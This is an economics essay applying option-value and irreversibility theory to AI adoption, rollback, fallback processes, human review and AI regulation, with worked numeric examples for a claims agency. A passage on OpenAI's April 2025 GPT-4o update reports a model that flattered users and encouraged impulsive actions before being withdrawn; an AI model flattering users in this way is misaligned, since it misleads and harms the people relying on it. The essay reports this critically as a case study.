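In his model, one number represents a company's technical position and reputation. The number moves randomly, and only the company can observe it. The company can pay a small fixed cost for an easily reversed patch, such as a minor adjustment to its AI model or a price change. It can also pay a larger cost for a pivot that is harder to reverse, such as a new base model. Either one immediately moves the number to a level the company has chosen. The best policy has two thresholds, while the one in McDonald and Siegel's model has a single threshold.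 The company patches when the number falls to the lower threshold, pivots when it rises to the upper one, and otherwise waits.

The company also controls how often it publishes results on performance and safety. In the model, it announces a short pause in publishing whenever the number is close to a threshold. Buhai therefore predicts that companies publish less just before a major release, and he describes how researchers could check this in release notes and evaluation reports. If he is right, an agency that relies on a vendor's published results would learn the least just before the biggest changes to the system.

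He also considers a company with debt, which can give its owners a reason to choose a release date that is bad for the company as a whole. If a new owner could easily reverse a patch after a takeover, debt does not affect when the company patches. Debt can distort the timing of a pivot, but the resulting loss cannot exceed the switching cost of the takeover, so irreversibility sets the limit.

The model describes what is best for the company, so harm to users matters only as far as it affects the company's payoff, for example by making buyers less willing to adopt the product. Buhai also assumes the random process rather than estimating it from data, so his thresholds explain a pattern of behavior, but a company or regulator cannot use them to decide when to act.

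### What the method needs to know

An oil company can estimate volatility from years of prices, but the agency has no such record of the harm a claims system does, and an older system's record may be a poor guide to a new one. If the agency knows only that volatility is between 10 and 40 percent, it can narrow the multiple only to between about 1.4 and 3.7.

The assumption that value follows a geometric Brownian motion is a bigger problem because it rules out sudden jumps. In the model, a firm that waits sees any decline as it happens and can keep waiting. But an agency might discover all at once that its system has been wrongly refusing claims for a year. Economists can add sudden losses to the model, but someone then has to specify how likely and how large they are, which the agency doesn't know.

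In the model, the firm also knows the project's present value and is uncertain only about its future value. In the claims example, the system is already good or bad, and the agency doesn't know which. The firm learns something every day just by waiting, whereas the agency learns nothing unless somebody runs a trial or, for some harms, puts the system to use.

Even a firm with good data has to choose a discount rate. Pindyck explains that if a traded asset moves exactly in step with the project, the asset's price already accounts for the risk, so the firm need not guess how investors feel about it. He suggests that a new product unrelated to existing ones might have no such asset. The firm can then still calculate a threshold, but no theory gives the correct discount rate without restrictive assumptions about preferences. Borison (2003), in *Real Options Analysis*, complains more generally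 that methods of valuing real options rest on assumptions that sometimes contradict one another and that their proponents often leave unstated.

To plan up to two years of trials, officials need to estimate only the chance that the system is harmful, the possible gains and losses, the share of harmful systems that a year of trials catches, and the cost of a year's delay. They may have to guess at all of these, but they can argue about each one separately and see which would change the decision. For example, if a year of trials caught only 30 percent of harmful systems, the agency should stop the trials after one year.

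## Checking whether irreversibility really favours caution

Better trials have so far always strengthened the agency's case for waiting, because acting now is worth 50 however good the trials are. Waiting is worth 40 + 40p, where p is the chance that a year of trials exposes a harmful system. But Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that the irreversibility effect does not hold in general. He also gave a condition for telling whether the prospect of learning favours more or less caution today.

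### Epstein's condition

Epstein compares two decision-makers who are equally uncertain today, one of whom will get better news before a second decision. Let x₁ be today's level of activity, x₂ the later level, z the unknown state of the world, and U the total payoff. Let π be the list of probabilities that the decision-maker will give to the possible states once the news is in. The best she can then do is worth

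J(x₁, π) = max Σ πᵢ U(x₁, x₂, zᵢ)

where she picks the best x₂ that x₁ still allows. Epstein's condition concerns the slope J₁, which is how much a little more activity today adds to J or takes from it. He evaluates it at the level of activity that is best with the better news.

- If J₁ is concave in π, better news makes the best level of activity today lower, or leaves it the same.
- If J₁ is convex in π, better news makes it higher, or leaves it the same.
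- If J₁ is neither, better news can push today's choice either way, depending on the probabilities and the kind of news.

The proof uses the fact that a decision-maker's possible later beliefs average out to what she believes today, because she can't expect news to move them in a particular direction. Better news spreads those beliefs further from their average without changing it. The wider spread raises the average of a convex function and lowers the average of a concave one. If J₁ is convex, better news therefore makes extra activity today worth more on average, and she should do more of it.

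J itself is always convex in π, but its slope need not be.

The agency's original choice needs no such test. Epstein proves directly that if an agency would wait when it expects less informative news, it would also wait when it expects more informative news. More informative news can only raise the value of waiting, and it arrives too late to change the value of acting. The proof fails if an agency that has already acted can also use the news.

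Irreversibility can still favor caution when the choice is made by degrees. In Epstein's example, a planner can pave any share of some farmland now and pave more later, but can never turn highway back into farms. The benefits in each period depend only on the land use in that period. An extra acre kept today matters only if the planner will later want at least that much farmland, so its later value is the larger of zero and the acre's expected worth. This value, the slope J₁ with respect to the amount of land kept, x₁, is therefore convex in π, and the planner should keep more land if she expects to learn more. Epstein adds that losing some detail in the news doesn't change today's choice if the planner would have paved too much in all the cases that detail separates, or in none of them.

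### When harm builds up

The farmland result depends on first-period paving affecting second-period benefits only by limiting the later choice. If harm accumulates, today's activity also changes how much damage later activity does.

Suppose the agency can hand over any number of offices this year and next and take them back at any time, but cannot undo the wrong decisions the system has already made. The first office saves nearly $60,000 a year, and each further office saves $1,000 less than the one before. The system is harmless with probability 0.8 and makes errors with probability 0.2. These errors become more expensive to deal with as they pile up. If the system has run for n office-years in total, another office-year costs $5,000 × n.

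If the agency will learn nothing, it has to plan on the average cost, $1,000 × n for the nth office-year. Its best plan is 20 offices in each year, because the twentieth office saves $40,000 a year, which equals the cost of the fortieth office-year.

If the agency will know the truth after the first year, it should start with 30 offices, then expand to 60 if the system is harmless and stop if it is not. The thirtieth office saves $30,000 and has a 0.2 chance of costing $150,000, so its saving equals its expected cost. The prospect of learning makes the agency bolder because it can stop before a second year of errors adds to the first.

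If the agency could undo past errors, at a cost of $60,000 for the first office-year and $1,000 more for each further one, it would start with about 43 offices instead of 30. So irreversibility does make the agency more cautious, but learning makes it less cautious, and here learning has the larger effect. Even the bolder plan hands over only half as many offices as the agency would if it knew the system was harmless.

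In Epstein's terms, the slope is convex over the range of beliefs at which the agency would keep using the system, but concave at the point where the agency would start to want past errors undone. Because the slope is neither convex nor concave overall, his condition is inconclusive. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* offers an easier test: the irreversibility effect holds if information is worth more to a decision-maker who has kept more flexibility. The agency fails this test because, up to 60 offices, it gains more from finding out whether to stop when it has handed over more of them.

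### The climate debate

Greenhouse gases accumulate in the same way, and economists have argued since the 1990s about whether the prospect of better climate science justifies larger or smaller cuts in emissions now. The gases are hard to remove from the atmosphere, but spending on pollution control is also hard to recover, and it will have been wasted if the damage turns out to be small.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, weighed these two losses against each other. A society that expects to learn might emit less today to avoid environmental damage it cannot reverse, or might invest less in control equipment it cannot resell. According to Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Kolstad's model assumes that society cannot reduce its pollution control from one period to the next, which means early precaution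 is no longer the best policy.

Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, found that society should start with a smaller environmental policy if it may be unable to scale the policy back later, and a larger one if it may be unable to scale it up. If it may be unable to do either, the best start can be larger or smaller. For a pollutant that accumulates, Saphores and Carr found that the answer also depends on how much uncertainty there is. When uncertainty is small, the two kinds of irreversibility have opposing effects, and there is no simple overall effect. When uncertainty is large enough, society should curb emissions at once.

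In 1997, Alistair and David Ulph showed, as Gollier and colleagues describe their work, that the irreversibility effect can fail even in a textbook model of global warming, so the best policy may allow more emissions today when society expects to learn. Times Higher Education called the research "controversial" and summarized it as an argument that cutting emissions now would be economically damaging. That claim is much larger than the result, which compares the best policy when better science is on the way with the best policy when it is not. Both policies may require deep cuts from actual emissions. In the example of the offices, an official who heard only that learning favors bolder use might hand over 60 offices, when the right number is 30.

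Gollier and colleagues asked whether economics supports the precautionary principle, and when expecting to learn more justifies more precaution. The 1992 Rio Declaration states the principle as follows: a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In their model, society consumes c₁ now and c₂ later. A share δ of today's consumption remains toxic, and each toxic unit does an unknown amount of damage, d. Society's later welfare is v(c₂ − d(δc₁ + c₂)), where v measures how much people value what is left after the damage.

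Better information has two effects in this model. It helps society to choose c₂ well, so society expects to be better off later and can afford to consume more now. But it also makes later consumption respond to news, so society takes larger risks when the news is good. A society that likes to save against future risk will therefore consume less now. Which effect is larger depends on two properties of v:

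- absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, which measures how much people dislike risk;
- absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, which measures how much a future risk makes them save.

Better information reduces today's consumption if P is at least 2A. The rule is exact for small risks, for damage that can take only two values, and for the family of utility functions in which risk tolerance is linear in wealth. Gollier and colleagues prove that, outside that family, the effect of better information always depends on the particular risk and news.

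The condition that P be at least 2A is demanding. In the most common form of v, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, determines both properties: at consumption c, A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c. The condition then holds only if γ is 1 or less. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and explaining the high returns on shares would take a value of about 30. If γ is that high, the prospect of better science is, in this model, a reason to consume somewhat more today.

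In their simulations, the effect of learning depends heavily on γ. When γ is 0.5, the prospect of news that would move the chance of high damage from 50 percent to 70 or 30 percent cuts the best consumption today from 10 to 4. If society cannot remove past pollution, the best consumption falls below 2. When γ is 1, the same news has no effect unless past pollution might later become a constraint. Gollier and colleagues suggest that this may explain why learning hardly affects the best policy in several well-known climate models, which assume a γ of 1. When γ is 2, learning raises consumption if society can remove past pollution. If it cannot, slightly more informative news lowers consumption at some points and raises it at others.

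Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, thought that economists had become too pessimistic about the irreversibility effect. They pointed out that Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it does not show that learning favours boldness. They also reexamined Epstein's example of a firm that must order machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. Epstein had found that better information can raise or lower the order. Narain and colleagues replied that the size of the more flexible order also varies. If workers can easily replace machines, a small order leaves the firm more able to adjust its output, and if they cannot, a large one does. In each case, better information moves the firm toward the more flexible order.

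This rescues the effect, but the firm now has to know how well workers can replace machines before it can say which order is the cautious one. Narain and colleagues accept that the effect fails when people strongly prefer steady consumption to a larger total, as some of Epstein's savers do. For example, someone has $100 to spend over three years and can put what is left after the second year into an investment that will either quadruple or lose three quarters of its value. If her γ is 0.5, learning the return before the second year's spending raises her first-year saving from about $72 to $74. If her γ is 2, learning it then lowers her saving from about $71 to $70. Based on simulations, Narain and colleagues attribute the failure to the wish for steady consumption rather than to dislike of risk, which agrees with Kolstad's claim that risk aversion and the irreversibility effect are separate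 matters.

They call such failures special cases. But the agency with accumulating errors adds up its savings and costs in dollars, with no preference for steady results, and learning still makes it bolder. This happens because each new error costs more as errors pile up. An AI system would share this feature if its mistakes overwhelmed the people who correct them, but not if its mistakes were independent and cost the same each time.

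*Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests a way to reduce both losses. In its model of climate and the economy, a temporary carbon tax can be better than a permanent one because it may preserve more flexibility. Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2012) conclude in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* that even climate sceptics have an incentive to reduce emissions, although some of them argue for doing nothing further until more is known, since people may not be causing the warming.

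### When waiting is the irreversible step

When too much sewage enters a lake, another species can replace its trout, and the trout may not return even after the sewage stops and the water is nearly as clean as before. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, used cases like this to study choices in which doing nothing is the irreversible step. An authority that builds a treatment plant and then learns that the lake was in no danger can let the pollution resume. If it waits and the lake passes the point of no return, building the plant later won't restore the lake.

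Fisher and Hanemann's correction for future learning works whichever step is irreversible. It is the value of future information to someone who acts now, minus its value to someone who waits. If it is positive, learning strengthens the case for acting. For the agency choosing whether to hand over all its claims for good, information is worth nothing after acting and 40p after waiting, so the correction is −40p, which favors waiting. For the authority with the lake, information is worth more after building the plant, so the correction strengthens the case for building. The calculation assumes that the same information arrives either way.

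Delay can also destroy something without closing off any later choice. Suppose that waiting a year costs the agency a permanent loss F in addition to the first year's benefit of 10. Waiting is then worth 40 + 40p − F, so it is better than acting now only if

40p > 10 + F

If the trials always expose a harmful system, the agency should wait if F is less than 30. If they catch only half of harmful systems, it should wait only if F is less than 10. If F is 30 or more, the agency should not wait, however accurate the trials are.

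Some of these losses may be deaths. If quicker decisions would get money to claimants who would otherwise die waiting, a system adopted next year does nothing for those who die this year. Their deaths belong in the calculation, but an official must count them only once, either in the first year's 10 or in F. A company that pauses may lose its lead to rivals who catch up. That loss is harder to value because it depends on what the rivals do with the lead.

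F may also depend on how good the system is. Bernanke's principle that only possible bad news affects whether to wait holds only if a late start still yields the full good outcome. Suppose instead that a year's delay permanently loses a share s of the 100. F is then 80s on average, and with perfect trials the agency should wait only if s is less than 37.5 percent. If the good outcome is worth 1,000 instead of 100, s must be less than 3.75 percent. A person who expects enormous benefits from AI therefore has an argument for haste, but she has to show that delay would permanently lose part of the benefits rather than postpone them.

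### The same argument about AI rules

A law that legislators cannot easily repeal is itself an irreversible step, so opponents of early AI regulation can use the option-value argument too. Rinehart (2025) does so in *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Rinehart argues that legislators hold a "regulatory real option", meaning that they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they see where problems arise, and that a premature rule risks getting governance wrong. This is a reply to the many people who worry about the "pacing problem", the gap between fast technology and slow law, and conclude that legislators should hurry.

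He does not think waiting leaves AI ungoverned. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, in addition to consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. He accepts that companies want clear rules because uncertainty is costly to them, but thinks badly designed state laws could leave everyone worse off than no new laws. He would leave speculative risks to the federal government, and he considers detecting existential risks more important than preventing them.

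This is the agency's argument for waiting, with a new law in place of the handover. It is strongest for laws that make companies spend heavily on compliance systems that, like Kolstad's pollution-control equipment, would be useless if the law changed. It is weaker for a law that expires after two years unless legislators renew it, because they can use what they learn almost as well as if they had passed nothing. Rinehart also leaves out how much of the harm done during the wait will be permanent. Existing law can compensate someone whom a system has wrongly refused a loan. For an existential risk, detection helps only while people can still prevent the harm, so it cannot replace prevention.

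Supporters of "radical optionality" agree that fixed rules may be premature but want governments to prepare now. Readers of the newsletter AI Frontiers, who debated the idea in 2026, describe it as separating two decisions that people often treat as one: building the capacity to act and deciding when to use it. Governments would gather information and hire experts before the need is urgent, and would avoid committing to brittle rules too early. The measures these readers discuss include reporting requirements, transparency mandates and protection for whistleblowers.

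In the claims example, this amounts to raising p. If the agency's trials would catch only 20 percent of harmful systems, waiting is worth 48 and acting at once is worth 50, so the agency should act at once. If better testing staff raised the share to 50 percent, waiting would be worth 60, so the agency could pay up to 10 for them. But if F is 10 or more, the same staff would be worth nothing to an agency whose handover is irreversible, because it should act at once with or without them.

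The readers' objections concern whether governments could use the capacity once they had it. One reader pointed to a Supreme Court ruling of June 29 that ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, and expected it to make building an expert staff very hard. Another wrote that an option is useful only to someone who knows when to exercise it, and that many small automated decisions may never give a clear signal. A third complained that every measure on the list responds to harm only after it happens, and wanted systems designed so that they cannot take unauthorized actions. This objection applies less to reporting requirements, which can reveal a problem in one place before others adopt the same system.

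### Finding the larger irreversible loss

An official can use these checks before relying on irreversibility as an argument for either side.

1. Write down what she could still change a year after acting, and a year after waiting, if the news turned out to be bad.
2. Estimate what each choice could lose for good, multiply by the probability of losing it, and count each loss once. Include the money that people could not recover and the harm that they could not repair.
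3. Estimate how much the coming information would be worth after each choice. If it would be worth as much after acting as after waiting, learning gives no reason to delay.
4. If she can act by degrees, check whether harm done today makes later harm more costly. If it does, and she would stop on bad news, the prospect of learning may justify doing more now.
5. Look for a version of either choice that is easier to reverse, such as a law with an expiry date or a handover of a few offices, and compare that version as well.

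## Pricing the ability to undo an AI-driven decision

Most handovers can be reversed, but at a cost. The agency can take the claims back only if it realizes in time that the system is harmful and still has some way to do the work. The rollback rate, r, is the chance that the agency notices the harm in time, multiplied by the chance that its attempt to undo the handover then works.

Suppose that a successful rollback at the end of the first year avoids the whole loss of 200. An agency that acts now still gains 10 in the first year and expects 80 from a good system. It loses 200 only if the system is harmful and the rollback fails, which has a probability of 0.2 × (1 − r). Acting now is therefore worth

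10 + 80 − 40(1 − r) = 50 + 40r

Acting now is worth 50 if the agency can never undo the handover and 90 if it always can. Waiting is worth 80 if trials always expose a harmful system, so acting now is better only if r, the share of harmful handovers the agency could notice and undo, is above 0.75. Weaker trials lower this threshold. If they catch a share p of harmful systems, waiting is worth 40 + 40p, and acting now is better if r is greater than p − 0.25. If trials catch half of harmful systems, for example, the agency should act now if it could notice and undo more than a quarter of harmful handovers.

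Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, considers a developer who does not know whether she will be able to reverse a change. Her best amount of development falls as the chance of irreversibility rises, from what she would choose if the change were surely reversible to what she would choose if it were surely irreversible. The agency's choice is all or nothing, so the same principle gives a threshold for r.

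### Buying a way back

Suppose the agency would notice 60 percent of harmful systems in time, but because its experienced officers are leaving, attempts to go back would work only half the time. Then the rollback rate r is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and acting now is worth 62. The agency can spend 8 to keep the old process running on a small scale, which raises the chance that undoing works to 0.9. The rollback rate rises by 0.24 to 0.54, which is worth 0.24 × 40 = 9.6. The agency should buy the fallback, since it would be 1.6 better off after the cost.

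The fallback works like insurance. It makes a difference only if the system is harmful, the agency notices, and the attempt to go back would otherwise have failed. The probability of all three is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 4.8 percent, and in that case the fallback saves 200. In the other 95 percent of cases, the old process will look like a waste of money, and someone will probably propose closing it.

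An agency that waits has no use for the fallback. If trials always expose harm, waiting is worth 80 and acting now with the fallback is worth 63.6, so the agency should wait and not spend 8 on the fallback. If trials catch only half of harmful systems, waiting is worth 60, so the agency should buy the fallback and act now.

Because the two chances multiply, improving one makes it more worthwhile to improve the other.

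| Chance of noticing harm in time | Chance that undoing works | r | Value of acting now, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 62.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 68.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 71.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 82.4 |

Better monitoring is worth 6 without the fallback and 10.8 with it. The fallback is worth 16 times the chance that the agency would notice a harmful system, so at a price of 8 it is worth buying only if that chance is above one half.

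### False alarms and the cost of going back

A fallback also makes an agency more likely to abandon a good system by mistake. Suppose its monitoring wrongly flags 5 percent of good systems, and that going back works as often with these as with harmful ones. Each time it works, the agency loses the 100 that the good system would have brought. The average loss is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2 without the fallback and 3.6 with it, because more of the attempts to go back succeed. The difference reduces the fallback's value from 9.6 to 8, which equals its price.

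Going back also costs money, because the agency has to recruit officers, reopen claims and compensate people. If each rollback costs 50, a successful one saves 150 instead of 200, and acting now is worth 50 + 30r. Even an agency that could always notice and undo a harmful handover would then do no better than one that waits for conclusive trials. Acting now is worth the same if a rollback costs nothing but recovers only three quarters of the loss. If a rollback costs 200 or more, the agency would rather live with the harm, and the handover is irreversible in practice.

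Costly reversal complicates the irreversibility effect when a decision-maker can choose how much to commit. Mäler shows that if every unit costs the same to restore, the prospect of better information can raise or lower the best initial commitment, depending on how large that commitment is. A fixed price per unit limits the loss from bad news, which can make a larger initial commitment safer. He suggests that this may explain why scholars disagree over climate policy. In a variant where restoring the first small amount costs almost nothing and the cost rises smoothly from there, he finds that the prospect of learning consistently favors a smaller initial commitment.

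### What it takes to restore something exactly

Software engineers face these questions with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as databases and email. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for undoing an agent's action exactly:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is responsible for the action can put that state back without anyone else's help.
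- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A complete log of the claims system's decisions may meet only the first of these conditions. If a claimant gave up her apartment because of a wrongful refusal, sending her a corrected letter doesn't get it back.

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes. They put 333 in the safest class, which includes tools that only read information. Of the other 203, they judged that 31 allow exact restoration and put 115 in the least reversible class. They drafted these labels with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, he moved 67 to a less reversible class and only 6 to a more reversible one. The draft may therefore overstate how reversible the tools are, though a review by one coauthor is weak evidence.

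Their experiments also show that a rollback can itself do damage. Restoring a file from a saved copy erased what a colleague had since written in it. Deleting a table that an agent had added to a database could also delete a row that somebody entered later, leaving the database exactly as it was at the start. The claims agency would have the same problem if it canceled every decision the system made in its first year, because most of them may have been right.

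Restoring an agent's own state may even repeat the harm. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with long-term memory, an agent that restarts from a saved point can send a payment twice unless it has a record of what it already did. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey provide any rollback mechanism. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's information, which its operator can always restore, from its effects on the world, which the operator can only sometimes reverse. For the agency, r should measure how often it can repair those effects, and a reliable off switch is weak evidence of that.

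### Why a veto is only as good as the person using it

People who don't understand a system can still veto its decisions or shut it down, but they can undo only the harm they notice. If the claims officers noticed 30 percent of harmful systems instead of 60 percent, even a perfect fallback would give a rollback rate of only 0.3. The fallback that costs 8 would then be worth 4.8.

Asking a person to approve each decision often doesn't help much. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, cites research on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's recommendations even when they are wrong. He thinks the cause is how organizations set up the review. To judge a recommendation, the reviewer has to redo the whole task with less information than the system had and under pressure to agree.

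The harm that people miss may also be the worst harm. Suppose half of harmful claims systems make obvious mistakes that cost 100, and the other half quietly refuse valid claims at a cost of 300. An agency that notices 90 percent of the obvious cases and 30 percent of the quiet ones notices 60 percent of harmful systems, but those systems account for only 45 percent of the harm. The fallback is worth buying only if the agency notices more than half of the harm, so the agency shouldn't buy it. An official who estimates r by counting past incidents will overstate it in the same way, and her count will also leave out incidents that nobody found.

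The fallback would be worth more if it also helped people notice problems with the system. If the old process handled a random sample of real claims, officers could compare its decisions with the system's. If this raised the chance of noticing from 0.6 to 0.7, the fallback's value would rise from 9.6 to 13.2.

### A model update withdrawn within days

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the model's behavior was clearly a problem. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

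OpenAI could roll back the software almost perfectly because it had kept the old version and controlled every copy. But the update had also encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive actions, and restoring the old model could not undo what people had done while the update was live. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. OpenAI has not estimated how many of them acted on bad advice.

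Tests before the release had not exposed the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of its release checks tested for flattery. Users notice flattery easily, so the company learned of it within days. Slightly worse medical advice might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

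### Released weights

OpenAI could not have rolled back GPT-4o if it had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it, as a commentator for the Marketing AI Institute pointed out soon after the rollback. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open model, but it cannot make anyone switch, and people who want the harmful behavior have a reason not to. Waghmare and Sufi apply the same principle to agents, treating a message to outsiders as irreversible even if the sender later deletes it.

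For released weights, the chance that undoing works is therefore close to zero, and so is r, even if the developer notices a problem quickly. Monitoring after release helps the developer warn people and improve its next model, but it can't bring the old one back, so the developer should spend more on testing beforehand. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) contains the same advice for agents: the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs in advance.

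### Staff cuts that employers reversed

Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service roles in July 2025 after introducing an AI voice bot, and reversed the cuts on August 21. The bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but the union said calls were rising and staff were having to work overtime. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles*, the bank then admitted it had not properly considered all relevant factors. The staff were well placed to see what was going wrong and had a union to object for them, but a person whose claim an AI system refuses usually has neither advantage.

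Refilling a post is easier than getting the same person back. Jacobs's *New data shows companies are rehiring former employees as AI falls short* reports that about 5.3 percent of laid-off employees later returned, based on data from the analytics firm Visier on 2.4 million workers at 142 companies. That figure covers layoffs for any reason, and many of the employers may never have wanted the workers back, so it is a poor measure of how many an employer could rehire if it tried. People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI are asked* describes a 2026 survey in which only 6.6 percent of US workers said they would refuse to return to a former employer under any circumstances. Nearly half would want a significant pay rise, and 43 percent would want a written guarantee of job security. These answers suggest that employers can often undo staff cuts if they offer better pay or job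 security.

The staffing firm Robert Half surveyed about 2,000 US hiring managers, and 32 percent said their organization had cut a role mainly because of AI and later rehired for it, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* gives the figure as 29 percent. Neither figure is a rollback rate, because calculating one would require the number of cuts that did harm, including those that the employer never recognized as mistakes or could not reverse.

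Some recent examples are not clear reversals either. In June 2026, Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years after its AI quality-control tools fell short. It did not say all of them had lost their jobs to AI, and some came from its suppliers. Companies don't always announce reversals, as Boston 25 News' *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* reported in October 2026, so nobody knows how common they are.

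### Skills that fade with use

The people who would notice harm may get worse at noticing it while the system is in use. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The clinics used the AI on some days and not on others, and the researchers looked only at examinations done without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4 percent (145 of 648) in the three months after.

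The study was observational, so something other than the AI may explain part of the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, for example, and younger people have fewer adenomas, though the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But the average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination hardly changed. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, this was the only study with direct evidence that doctors lose skills through using AI.

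A Norwegian trial has since tested whether the loss lasts. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 percent before and 36.3 percent afterwards. Neither change was statistically significant. The trial can't rule out a small loss, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

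Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work. If so, skills may weaken during use and recover afterwards. Staff could then take over again if the decision were undone, but they would be less likely to notice the harm in the first place, because they have to notice it while still using the system. If claims officers became worse at noticing by the same proportion as the Polish doctors, about a fifth, their chance of noticing would fall from 0.6 to 0.47. This is just below the level at which the fallback is worth its cost, unless the officers keep in practice by deciding some real claims themselves.

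### Should irreversible decisions stay with people?

Li uses Arrow and Fisher's work to argue that people should keep the lead in some tasks done entirely on computers, such as planning a patient's cancer treatment. He thinks these tasks depend on a kind of "metis", or practical knowledge that comes from experience, that nobody can write down as rules. One of the five traits he looks for in such tasks is that their consequences are irreversible. He argues that an AI system that maximizes expected value treats each decision as a one-off calculation, underweights quasi-option value, and so commits too early.

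Li would have people lead, with AI in support, when a task scores high on at least three of five traits: irreversibility, dependence on human relationships, rules that are open to interpretation, opponents who adapt, and the need for a particular person to answer for the result. Under this rule, irreversibility alone is not enough to put people in the lead.

Arrow and Fisher's result doesn't depend on who makes the decision, since committing a patient to chemotherapy gives up the same later choices whether a doctor or a computer does it. The claims agency maximizes expected value and still waits, because it counts the later choice. Henry criticized human planners for leaving that choice out. An extra penalty on irreversible acts could correct an AI system that makes the same mistake, but it would distort the choices of a system that already counts the value of waiting, as Mäler notes of subsidies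 for keeping options open. Users would have to test whether a particular system counts it.

Li's argument also applies only when a decision can wait. In one of his examples, a moderator must decide whether to remove a post during a political crisis, and Li notes that leaving it up may contribute to violence. Reserving the decision for a slower human reviewer could then cause lasting harm.

Even where waiting is possible, Arrow and Fisher's reasoning supports keeping a task with people only until the evidence is good enough. The claims agency, for example, waits so that it can adopt a good system later. Li accepts that individual tasks can move to AI, as simple tax preparation largely has, but he expects that some tasks will always be reserved for people. His argument that somebody must be answerable for certain decisions may justify reserving them permanently, but it has nothing to do with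 option value.

Requiring human approval also takes up people's time. Waghmare and Sufi calculated that, across records of 1,209 ordinary agent runs, a rule based on reversibility would have asked a person for permission 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. In separate records of attacks on agents, they could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action, and the rule would have asked about all 29. A simpler rule that asked only before an agent changed something would have asked about 18. The reversibility rule covered the other 11 only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak. Nobody actually answered these requests, so the figures don't show how carefully people would have read them.

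Whether a decision needs human review depends on the expected loss remaining after any rollback and the cost of the reviewer's time. Suppose a careful review costs $5 and catches every mistake. An irreversible act with a 1 percent chance of losing $100 has an expected loss of $1, so it isn't worth reviewing. An act with a 1 percent chance of losing $100,000 and a rollback rate of 0.5 has an expected loss of $500, so it is. A rule that sent only irreversible acts to people would review the first act and skip the second.

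## Adding up reversibility lost through many small decisions

An organization can lose the ability to reverse a change without anyone deciding to give it up. Suppose each of the agency's 100 offices decides for itself when to hand its claims to the AI system. The agency can undo the handover only while at least 20 offices keep trained staff, who would retrain the others and take over the urgent claims. With fewer than 20, the agency can no longer run the old process at all, and the offices that held out have to adopt the system too.

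If all 100 offices convert now, the handover is irreversible and worth 50, as before. If 80 convert and 20 wait a year, the agency gains only 8 in the first year. Suppose it always notices harm by the end of that year and can undo it at no cost. It then converts the last 20 offices if the system is good and takes back the other 80 if it is bad, so the plan is worth 8 + 80 = 88. Converting the last 20 offices immediately would add 2 in the first year but reduce the value of later years by 40.

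No office sees that loss. An office that converts now instead of next year gains its share of the first-year benefit, 0.1, or $100,000. It risks nothing by converting early while the agency can still undo the handover, so the first 80 offices are right to convert. The 81st office can do the same calculation with the same figures, but the calculation assumes that the agency can still undo the handover, and the 81st conversion makes that impossible.

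| Offices converted now | Can the agency go back? | Value to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing to undo | 80 |
| 60 | Yes | 86 |
| 80 | Yes | 88 |
| 81 | No | 48.1 |
| 100 | No | 50 |

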